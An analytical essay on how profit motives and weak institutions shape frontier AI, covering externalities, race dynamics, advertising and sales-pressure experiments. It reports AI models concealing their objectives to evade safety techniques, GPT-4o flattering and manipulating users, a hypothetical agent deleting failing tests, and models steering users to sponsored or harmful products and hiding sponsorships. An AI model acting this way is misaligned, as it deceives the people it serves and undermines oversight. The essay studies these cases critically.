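# Commercial Control of Advanced AI and the Readiness of Institutions to Govern It

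## The two worries and the argument that joins them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them. Agents are programs that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out on a computer. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier developers decide how capable the next model will be, when it goes on sale and which safeguards come with it.

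Critics of this arrangement have two worries. The first is that companies seeking revenue, and others with their own aims, may use AI for narrow gain, meaning a benefit to those who direct it that leaves other people with harms or risks they did not accept. The second is that legislatures, regulators, courts and international bodies may be too slow or too weak to correct a bad course while that is still possible.

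### What the technology does and who pays for it

At the start of 2026, a leading model could do about four hours' worth of a person's work with 50% reliability, according to the evaluator METR's estimate for one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the estimate in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to show how far AI had come since 2024. Newer models have well exceeded that level. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that by October Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that its models wrote a large and growing share of its code and did more and more of its research, including safety research. The company also told them that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment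 might decline as a result.

Developers answer such dangers partly with safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Amodei writes that in mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested its models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. These included a classifier, a second program that checks the model's output and blocks anything that looks like help with such a weapon. Anthropic had no legal obligation to add the classifier and has none to keep it.

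All this costs a great deal. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The company's spending commitments are more significant than either loss. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

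OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and deserve more caution. According to reports gathered in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, flat for two months and some 20% below its own target, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own the data centers behind the model makers, have together committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026).

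Customers pay part of the bill and investors fund the rest. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It ended the day of the sale worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. People who buy shares at such prices expect growth, and a developer with spending commitments this large needs it, whatever its founders think about money.

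### The worries in their authors' words

The best-known statement of the first worry is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published on June 4, 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

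The central sentence is that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," and the signatories add that they do not believe specially designed corporate governance is enough to change this. Their reasoning turns on information. The companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the protections work and how large the risks are. In 2024 they had only weak duties to tell governments any of it and no duty to tell anyone else. Employees could have filled the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks in question broke no law. So the signatories asked companies to promise four things:

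- no contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for it
- an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a qualified independent body
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, trade secrets aside
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed

The letter is limited as evidence. It contains testimony about incentives from people well placed to see them, but it documents no particular harm. The phrase "weak obligations" is also less accurate than it was, because California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of their safety practices.

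The second worry comes from Amodei, who writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether society, with its present politics and technology, has the "maturity" to use it. He does not define maturity, but he gives examples of what its absence would look like, including one about surveillance. It would probably not violate the US Constitution for the government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody used to worry much about that, because no agency could have listened to all the recordings. AI can transcribe and connect them to work out which citizens are loyal, which removes that practical protection without any change in the law.

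Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, which readers should keep in mind. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay as much a long "marketing message" as a call to action, since Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful developer, though he did not think Amodei insincere. Some of the essay's claims suit Amodei, above all that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable," which a company that intends to keep building would like to be true. The claims that go against his interests deserve more weight than the rest. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, grants that this is awkward for a chief executive to say, and thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably not up to the job of controlling them.

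### The argument in four premises

Neither text sets its reasoning out in steps. Put in order, the argument that joins the two worries runs like this:

1. Profit-seeking and otherwise self-interested actors direct frontier AI.
2. Their interests diverge from the public's where the stakes are highest.
3. Their own restraints fail under pressure.
4. Public institutions are not ready to correct them.

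Conclusion: serious harm is likely unless one of the four changes.

The first premise is close to a plain description and does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. It also covers more than companies. Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that compete in AI second, undemocratic states with large data centers third and AI companies last. The obvious exception to the premise is a company that has bound itself to something besides profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust with the power to elect most of the board. How much such arrangements restrain a company is a question for the third premise.

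The second premise rests on an idea from economics. Suppose a restaurant vents its fryer into a courtyard that forty households share. A filter would cost the owner $300 a month. Each household would pay $20 a month to be rid of the smell, so the smell does $800 worth of harm and the filter is plainly worth having. The owner does not buy it, because the $300 would be his and the $800 is other people's. The smell is an externality: a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. (Benefits count as well. If the owner plants a tree, the neighbors enjoy the shade for nothing.)

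Anthropic's classifier is a filter of this sort. Amodei says it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. Most of the people it protects from an epidemic are not Anthropic's customers. He expects that developers may be tempted to drop such safeguards to save money, and calls this a "classic negative externalities problem" that no single company can solve on its own.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds the same pattern in the company's prospectus. About 30% of it deals with risks, which it presents as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the cost, and he wants the company to publish a second statement on risks to everyone else. I would not read much into the omission, since a prospectus exists to tell investors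 what they are buying. Some of his cases, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged innocent people, also did not involve frontier AI. The prospectus itself contains stronger evidence. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody could pay for the damage, the prospect of a lawsuit cannot make a developer account for the full cost in advance.

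A good reply to the second premise is that the restaurant would soon buy the filter if the smell put off diners. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's safety work has made its models more reliable and easier to control, and that businesses pay for this. So the market does supply the kind of safety that customers notice, but the premise is about harms to other people.

The record on the third premise is mixed. Amodei expects the commercial race to make it "increasingly hard" to attend to the risk of models acting on their own, and concludes that the only solution is legislation. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the frontier by itself, wants any slowdown to bind the whole industry, and says it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to build better AI. Yet restraints do sometimes hold. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful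 purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Anthropic lost the customer but kept its position. One refusal by one developer does not refute the premise, but it does rule out the version in which restraints always fail.

Amodei's main evidence for the fourth premise is political. He writes that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest measures struggle to pass, and that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it hard to restrain it at all. The laws in California and New York are evidence against the premise, as is the prospectus. Chakravorti traces the prospectus to the railway manias, after which investors gained the right to be told what could go wrong. This example shows that institutions do learn,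 though in this case they learned after the crash.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises show that nobody would prevent a serious harm, but the conclusion also requires the assumption that the technology is dangerous enough to cause one if left alone. Someone who thought frontier AI posed little danger could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. Amodei accepts a cautious form of this assumption. He rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but he treats it as a real risk and thinks the odds of avoiding it are good if people act decisively.

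### How the two halves depend on each other

Neither worry is enough alone. The four cases look like this:

| | Institutions ready | Institutions unready |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction good** | Developers aim at broad benefit, and public bodies catch the mistakes they miss. | Results depend on the developers' goodwill and skill. An honest error, or a new owner with other aims, meets no check. |
| **Direction bad** | Rules, inspections and lawsuits push costs back onto those who cause them. Harm happens but stays limited. | Narrow gain meets no check. This is the case the argument describes. |

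Critics think the world is in the bottom right-hand cell or heading there. It can move up if what developers want or what is profitable changes, or left if public bodies become more capable. I would trust the top right-hand cell least, even though it looks comfortable, because it lasts only as long as the people in charge stay both well-meaning and competent.

The two questions affect each other, though the table separates them. Bad direction can keep institutions unready. A regulator cannot act on risks that developers keep to themselves, which was the complaint in the 2024 letter, and money on this scale buys political resistance to new rules. Ready institutions can also improve direction. If the city requires every restaurant to fit a filter, no owner loses business to a rival by fitting one, and the owners who wanted to behave well can afford to.

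An institution that is ready to govern AI may also have the wrong aims and use its abilities to pursue them. In the dispute over military use, the government wanted to remove limits that the developer, Anthropic, wanted to keep. The Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

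## When profit and the public interest part ways

The second premise is that private and public interests diverge. Testing it requires a closer look at narrow gain first, because many problems with AI are unrelated to profit and most profitable activity harms nobody.

### What counts as narrow gain

Whether a benefit counts as narrow gain depends on who directs the AI system and which drawbacks other people have accepted. Directing a system covers building it, releasing it and writing its instructions. Accepting a drawback means knowing roughly what it is and being free to refuse it. A traveler who books a cheap flight with a six-hour layover has accepted the layover, unless her booking assistant left out a better flight because another airline paid a commission.

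Most profit is not narrow gain. Suppose a bakery pays $30 a month for a model to do its bookkeeping, which used to take up evenings worth $200 to the owner. She and the developer both gain, and nobody else loses. If the model instead replaces a bookkeeper, he loses income without having agreed to it, but the bakery gains what he loses. A definition of narrow gain that included his loss would also cover every product that displaced a worse one. Economists distinguish such losses from externalities proper, and narrow gain excludes them too.

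Misalignment is a technical failure in which a system pursues goals that nobody chose. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test so that the program seems to work. This doesn't help the agent's owner, and nobody at the developer wanted it. In misuse, a customer chooses the harm, as when a fraudster uses a model to write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. The developer collects its usual fee but also gets bad publicity that it doesn't want.

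The categories overlap when a developer saves money on prevention. Suppose it could have blocked the letters with a filter but left it out because pensioners are not its customers. The fraud is still misuse, and the developer's saving is also narrow gain. Misalignment and narrow gain overlap in the same way when a developer ships a misaligned model early because another month of testing would cost it sales.

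### A harm larger than the firm

A company's interests diverge most clearly from the public's when the harm it causes falls on outsiders, as the smell from the restaurant did. They diverge much further when the harm exceeds what the company is worth.

Suppose a release would earn a firm $20 billion but carries a 0.5% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion in harm, mostly to people who never bought anything from the firm. Society's expected loss is 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion. If the $20 billion is the whole benefit, the release leaves society $30 billion worse off on average and should not happen. But the firm is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It expects to gain $15 billion overall, so it goes ahead with the release.

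Two legal rules produce this result. When claims exceed what a company owns, bankruptcy divides up its assets and leaves the rest of the claims unpaid. Limited liability then stops the victims from pursuing the shareholders for the rest, so a person who paid $83 for a share can lose at most $83. Both rules exist for good reasons. Few people would buy shares in an airline if a crash could cost them their homes. But once the harm exceeds $1 trillion, its size no longer affects the firm's calculation, and a $100 trillion accident would cost its owners no more than a $10 trillion one. The firm will go ahead with a release at any chance of disaster below 2%, whereas society should accept nothing above 0.2%.

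The victims might not collect even the $1 trillion. Most of a technology company's market value is expected future profits, which would vanish with the accident.

The calculation includes only money. Executives also have consciences, and families who would have to live through the disaster, so a real firm may be more careful than the one in the calculation, though how careful depends on who is in charge.

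Insurance would change the result if the law made the firm buy cover for the whole harm. A fair premium, excluding the insurer's own costs, would be $50 billion, and the firm would cancel the release. The premium would also give the firm a financial reason to add safeguards. If a safeguard cost $10 billion and cut the chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.05%, it would save the uninsured firm only $4.5 billion in expected losses, so the firm would not use it. With insurance, the same safeguard would cut the premium from $50 billion to $5 billion, and the firm could go ahead with the release and earn $5 billion.

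No firm would buy such a policy voluntarily, since nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay. No insurer could sell it either, because none has $10 trillion, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that it doubts the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer would also have to know that the chance was 0.5%, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. Legislators could make firms liable for more of the losses, but that would not increase what the firms are able to pay.

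### An update that users liked

A company can also harm its own users by giving them what they seem to want. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it markedly more sycophantic. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI counted mental health and emotional over-reliance among the possible dangers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

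The cause was how OpenAI scores answers during training. Late in training, the model answers prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers using reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

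OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model," a decision it now says was wrong. The update reached everyone on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

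Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it." He is describing misalignment, and he is right about the training stage: OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit sycophancy, and nobody there intended to make a sycophantic model. The launch is harder to classify. OpenAI does not mention revenue as a reason, and there is no evidence that it saw the harm and went ahead for the money. But it did let customers' approval outweigh the judgment of people whose job was to notice problems. Any consumer business measures approval first, so a company can drift into this sort of harm without anyone deciding to.

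OpenAI deserves credit for the quick withdrawal and for promising to block future launches over bad behavior even when user tests look good.

### Advertising inside the conversation

A company that earns more the longer people use its product has a reason to hold their attention. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, gives this as one reason for keeping ads out of its assistant. It uses the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits and sleeping environment, while one that depends on ads would also consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers reward time spent in the product, although the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that ad incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets.

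Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and subscribers, so it gives up little revenue by refusing ads. It also left open the possibility of reversing the policy, and promised only to explain why if it did.

OpenAI made the opposite choice early in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ads in ChatGPT were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. The Daily Upside pointed out that this rate doesn't guarantee $1 billion over a full year, and that in April OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. Both figures are small compared with the company's total revenue, but OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts the audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

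OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers do not see private conversations, and that advertising does not influence the answers. It chooses ads using the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, other context from their use of ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model interprets the chat and proposes ads, while a separate system writes the reply. If this description is accurate, most of this is ordinary commerce. People get a capable assistant free, they can see the ads, and many could not or would not pay for a subscription.

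Advertising in chatbots would benefit companies at users' expense if the answers themselves began to favor advertisers, and two experiments suggest how. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models would recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, suggested favoring airlines that paid a commission but left the model free to put the traveler first. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to travelers who seemed well off 64% of the time and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored loan from a predatory lender 71% of the time.

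*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people. The study asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so a reader choosing blindly would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterward, readers who had noticed any bias said which books they thought the system had promoted. The accuracy column gives the share of those guesses that were right, with readers who had noticed no bias scored as zero.

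| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

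Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Persuasion did make a significant difference, and labels did not significantly reduce its effect (61.2% without them, 55.5% with them). If OpenAI's system works as the company describes, it is much closer to the second row than to the third. That depends almost entirely on the promise that ads do not influence the answers, which outsiders cannot easily check. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such a system is hard without access to its objectives and logs.

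Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) replicated part of the flight experiment and found that when users added a short request for a table, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. But users have to suspect bias before they think to add the request, and fewer than one in four of the readers whom the unlabeled chatbots tried to persuade reported any.

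Whether OpenAI's promise will last depends partly on money. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, argued from the history of Amazon, Google and Facebook that platforms serve their users well while they grow, then profit at their expense as growth slows. He and fellow researchers found that the most-clicked sponsored products on Amazon cost 17% more than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data and that the company clearly marks its ads. OpenAI revised its ad rules four times between March and August and now accepts some health and finance ads, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Rules change often in a new business, so this is weak evidence of decline, but it is the direction Anthropic predicted.

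### Models under sales pressure

Many people use frontier models through another company's shop or help desk, and that company writes the system prompt. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how models behave when that prompt pushes sales. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail in which the products with the highest margins were also the most likely to harm the buyer. They ran each scenario at five levels of pressure, from a neutral prompt to one that included the words "Revenue is the only metric" and told the model to leave out caveats that might make a buyer hesitate.

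One AI model played the customer and probed for bad behavior. A second, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from 1 (the model under test protected the customer) to 10 (it complied fully with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. At the highest pressure, Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures and GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of cases. The other six models failed in 17% to 41% of cases, and Grok 4.1 failed most often. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from calling the doctor. In another conversation, Gemini 3 Pro identified a bathroom cleaner as a potentially lethal mixture in its written reasoning, but still recommended it and said to close the door and let it work.

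None of the eight models became significantly more reluctant as the possible harm rose from a wasted purchase to a death, and five behaved significantly worse in the more dangerous scenarios. The paper's title refers to this result.

The numbers should be read with some caution. Claude Opus 4.5 graded its own performance, though human graders agreed closely with it on a sample of 100 conversations, and rival models used as judges gave Claude a similar advantage. The simulated customers were looking for failures, so the percentages do not measure how often real shoppers encounter one. Petrova and Burden also do not report how many times they ran each scenario, though a 3% failure rate on five finance scenarios cannot come from one run each. In one of their worst examples, Mistral Large was under no sales pressure and had been told to put safety first, yet it helped a 19-year-old plan an elaborate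 deception of their parents about a trip to Syria. Commercial pressure therefore cannot explain every failure, though harmful compliance was about six times as high under the most extreme prompt as under the neutral one.

*MemeEconomy* (2026), a later experiment, reports that all ten models tested behaved worse when they themselves faced simulated economic desperation, by an average of 14.8 percentage points on its main measure of harmful conduct.

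In the sales experiment, the shop that wrote the prompt would gain, and its customers would bear the risk. The developer's role is to sell the shop a model that follows the prompt. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 indicate that a developer can train a model to resist, so the failures of the other six were avoidable. But avoiding them may not be profitable for the developer, because the shop buys the model.

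### How little of the value innovators keep

Defenders of commercial AI can fairly object that the evidence so far covers harm and leaves out the benefits, most of which go to people outside the companies. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes an estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to customers, mainly as lower prices. Innovators keep around 7% at first, but their extra profit shrinks by some 20% a year as patents lapse and rivals copy or improve on the idea. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) adds estimates for major industries and reaches the same conclusion.

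In the invented release, the firm's $20 billion was the only benefit. If it were instead 2.2% of the total benefit, society would gain about $900 billion against an expected loss of $50 billion. The release would be worth making as long as the firm kept less than 40% of the benefit. Anyone who judges AI companies by the harm they might do, without asking what their customers gain, will condemn many releases that should go ahead.

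However, this reply does not give the firm a reason to buy the missing safeguard, which would still cost $10 billion and spare society $45 billion in expected losses. Only $4.5 billion of that saving would be the firm's own. So the distortion may affect how much care the firm takes more than whether it releases the system. The people who bear the risk may also be different from those who benefit, in which case an average gain does little for those at risk.

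The estimate starts from productivity, which leaves out damage that nobody pays for, so it shows who gets the benefits of innovation but not who suffers the harm. It is also an average across industries. Drug makers, with strong patents, may keep a large share of the gains, while weather forecasters keep almost nothing. Frontier AI resembles both. Information is cheap to copy once someone has produced it, which helps imitators, but few companies can afford to train a leading model.

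Nordhaus used his figures to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Share prices rose as if the new companies would keep 90% of the value they created, which would have been worth about $6 trillion to their owners. He estimated that the owners' share was closer to $400 billion. If investors in AI have made the same mistake, developers will be under pressure to keep more of the value they create than competition would normally allow, and advertising is one way they could try to do so.

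Firms also neglect some valuable uses because they capture only a small share of the value they create. Suppose a system that warns small farmers of crop disease would cost $100 million to build and be worth $2 billion to them. A developer that captured 2.2% of that value would get $44 million, less than the system cost, so it would build something else. This leaves a large gap between what is profitable and what is worth doing, though it is not narrow gain, because the farmers end up no worse off. Charity fills some of the gap. Anthropic, for instance, gives nonprofits a discount and has brought its tools to educators in more than 60 countries. Advertising fills some too, since it pays for free services that people with little money can use.

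### What customers and courts can correct

Customers discipline a firm best when they pay for the product themselves and can see what is wrong with it. A business whose coding agent breaks its software will switch to another, which is why AI developers spend so much on making models reliable and easy to control. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, they could see the problem, and OpenAI rolled the update back within days.

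The market won't protect users from harms they never notice. After their session, the readers in the book experiment could swap their choice for a dollar. Those the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else, and only about 5% changed their minds after learning of the steering. They may have liked the books, in which case the steering did little harm. But a traveler who pays double for a flight and goes home content has lost money, and the company won't learn of the problem from a satisfied customer. Nor will the market protect a user who is not the paying customer. The patient who asks a supplement seller's chatbot about blood thinners can complain, but the seller is the one paying for the chatbot and may be pleased with the sales.

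Courts can address some of these cases. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 on behalf of several states, seeking records on its advertising, handling of user data and protections for minors. Such cases deter a company if the injured person can be found and can prove what caused the harm, and if the company can pay. A few dollars' overcharge on a flight doesn't meet the first condition in practice, because nobody sues over it alone.

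Reputational damage and lawsuits also depend on people finding out, which gives companies a reason to keep risks to themselves. A developer that publishes an alarming test result gives customers a reason to leave and opponents a document to use in court. AI employees made this complaint in their 2024 letter. In the flight experiment, the models themselves often hid the relevant fact. Claude Opus 4.5, which had put the traveler first more often than most, failed to disclose a sponsorship 98% of the time. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is mixed evidence. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but a week later it published a detailed account of its mistakes. By then hundreds of millions of people had been able to see the problem, so silence would have gained it little.

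These corrections weaken as the harm grows and falls more on people who are not customers. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never learn which model it was, and has no subscription to cancel. If she does find out and sues, she will be one of many claimants against a company that cannot pay them. The premise is therefore strongest for rare disasters that harm outsiders and weakest for visible faults in products that people buy for themselves. This is true even without rivalry between firms, which makes caution more expensive.

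## Competition and the price of holding back alone

A company that spends three extra months testing a model loses three months of sales, and if it has rivals, it may also lose customers, engineers and investors to them. Without rivals, it would keep its customers because they would have nowhere else to go. Race dynamics is the pressure on each developer to be less cautious because a rival may otherwise get ahead. Well-meaning developers feel it too, since one that falls far behind loses influence over how AI develops as well as its profits.

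### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are about to train stronger models. Each can hold back for some months to build safeguards, or press on. They earn $8 billion each if both hold back and $7 billion each if both press on, because rushing is expensive. If only one presses on, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Pressing on also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt both firms through lawsuits, bans and frightened customers. Every firm that presses on therefore costs both firms an expected loss, L. One firm's result, in billions of dollars, looks like this:

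| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 8 | 3 − L |
| **Firm presses on** | 10 − L | 7 − 2L |

If the rival holds back, pressing on is better when 10 − L is more than 8, which means L is below 2. If the rival presses on, pressing on too is better when 7 − 2L is more than 3 − L, which means L is below 4.

When L is below 2, a firm does better by pressing on, whatever its rival does. At L = 1, both firms press on and get 5 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a firm that was certain its rival would hold back would still get 9 by pressing on, compared with 8 by holding back.

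When L is between 2 and 4, neither firm gains by changing course alone, whether both are holding back or both are pressing on. At L = 3, a firm whose rival holds back gets 8 by holding back too and 7 by pressing on. A firm whose rival presses on gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing on too. Each firm therefore gets 7 less when both press on than when both hold back. A firm's best choice depends heavily on how much it trusts its rival. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above (4 − L)/2, which is 50% at L = 3 and 75% at L = 2.5.

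When L is above 4, holding back is always the better choice. At L = 5, for example, a firm facing a reckless rival loses 2 by holding back and 3 by pressing on. A firm that believes L is above 4 therefore has reason to hold back even without a treaty or a promise from anyone.

Nobody knows the true value of L, so the game each firm thinks it is playing depends on its beliefs about risk. Suppose one firm puts L at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The first will press on whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it will press on too, because by its own estimate it gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back alone. In this range, the less worried firm's choice determines what both firms do, even though the other would gladly have held back alongside a rival that shared its fears.

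L also covers only the firms' own losses, which may be a small part of the harm, as in the $10 trillion accident. A well-meaning developer would add the public's losses to its own, and if that brought its L above 4, it would hold back alone. But the game assumes that each firm that presses on adds the same amount of danger. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can reject that assumption and argue, roughly as Anthropic does, that leaving the market to them would make the world less safe.

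### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

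A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how able any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth safety times enmity, or s × e. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. Safety then settles at µ/(en), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce it, while a larger µ increases it because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

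Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases in which teams know only their own ability and in which they know everyone's. With µ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

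The paper describes an unexpected result, which is that information about teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. When abilities are public, the leader knows how far ahead it is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close second pushes it to take risks. More generally, the danger comes from a leader that knows it is barely ahead, or a weak team that knows it can win only by taking large risks.

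This does not mean that developers should keep quiet about safety, because the information in the model is about how capable a team is. In the two-firm game with L between 2 and 4, a firm needs to know whether its rival is holding back, so that information helps. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements.

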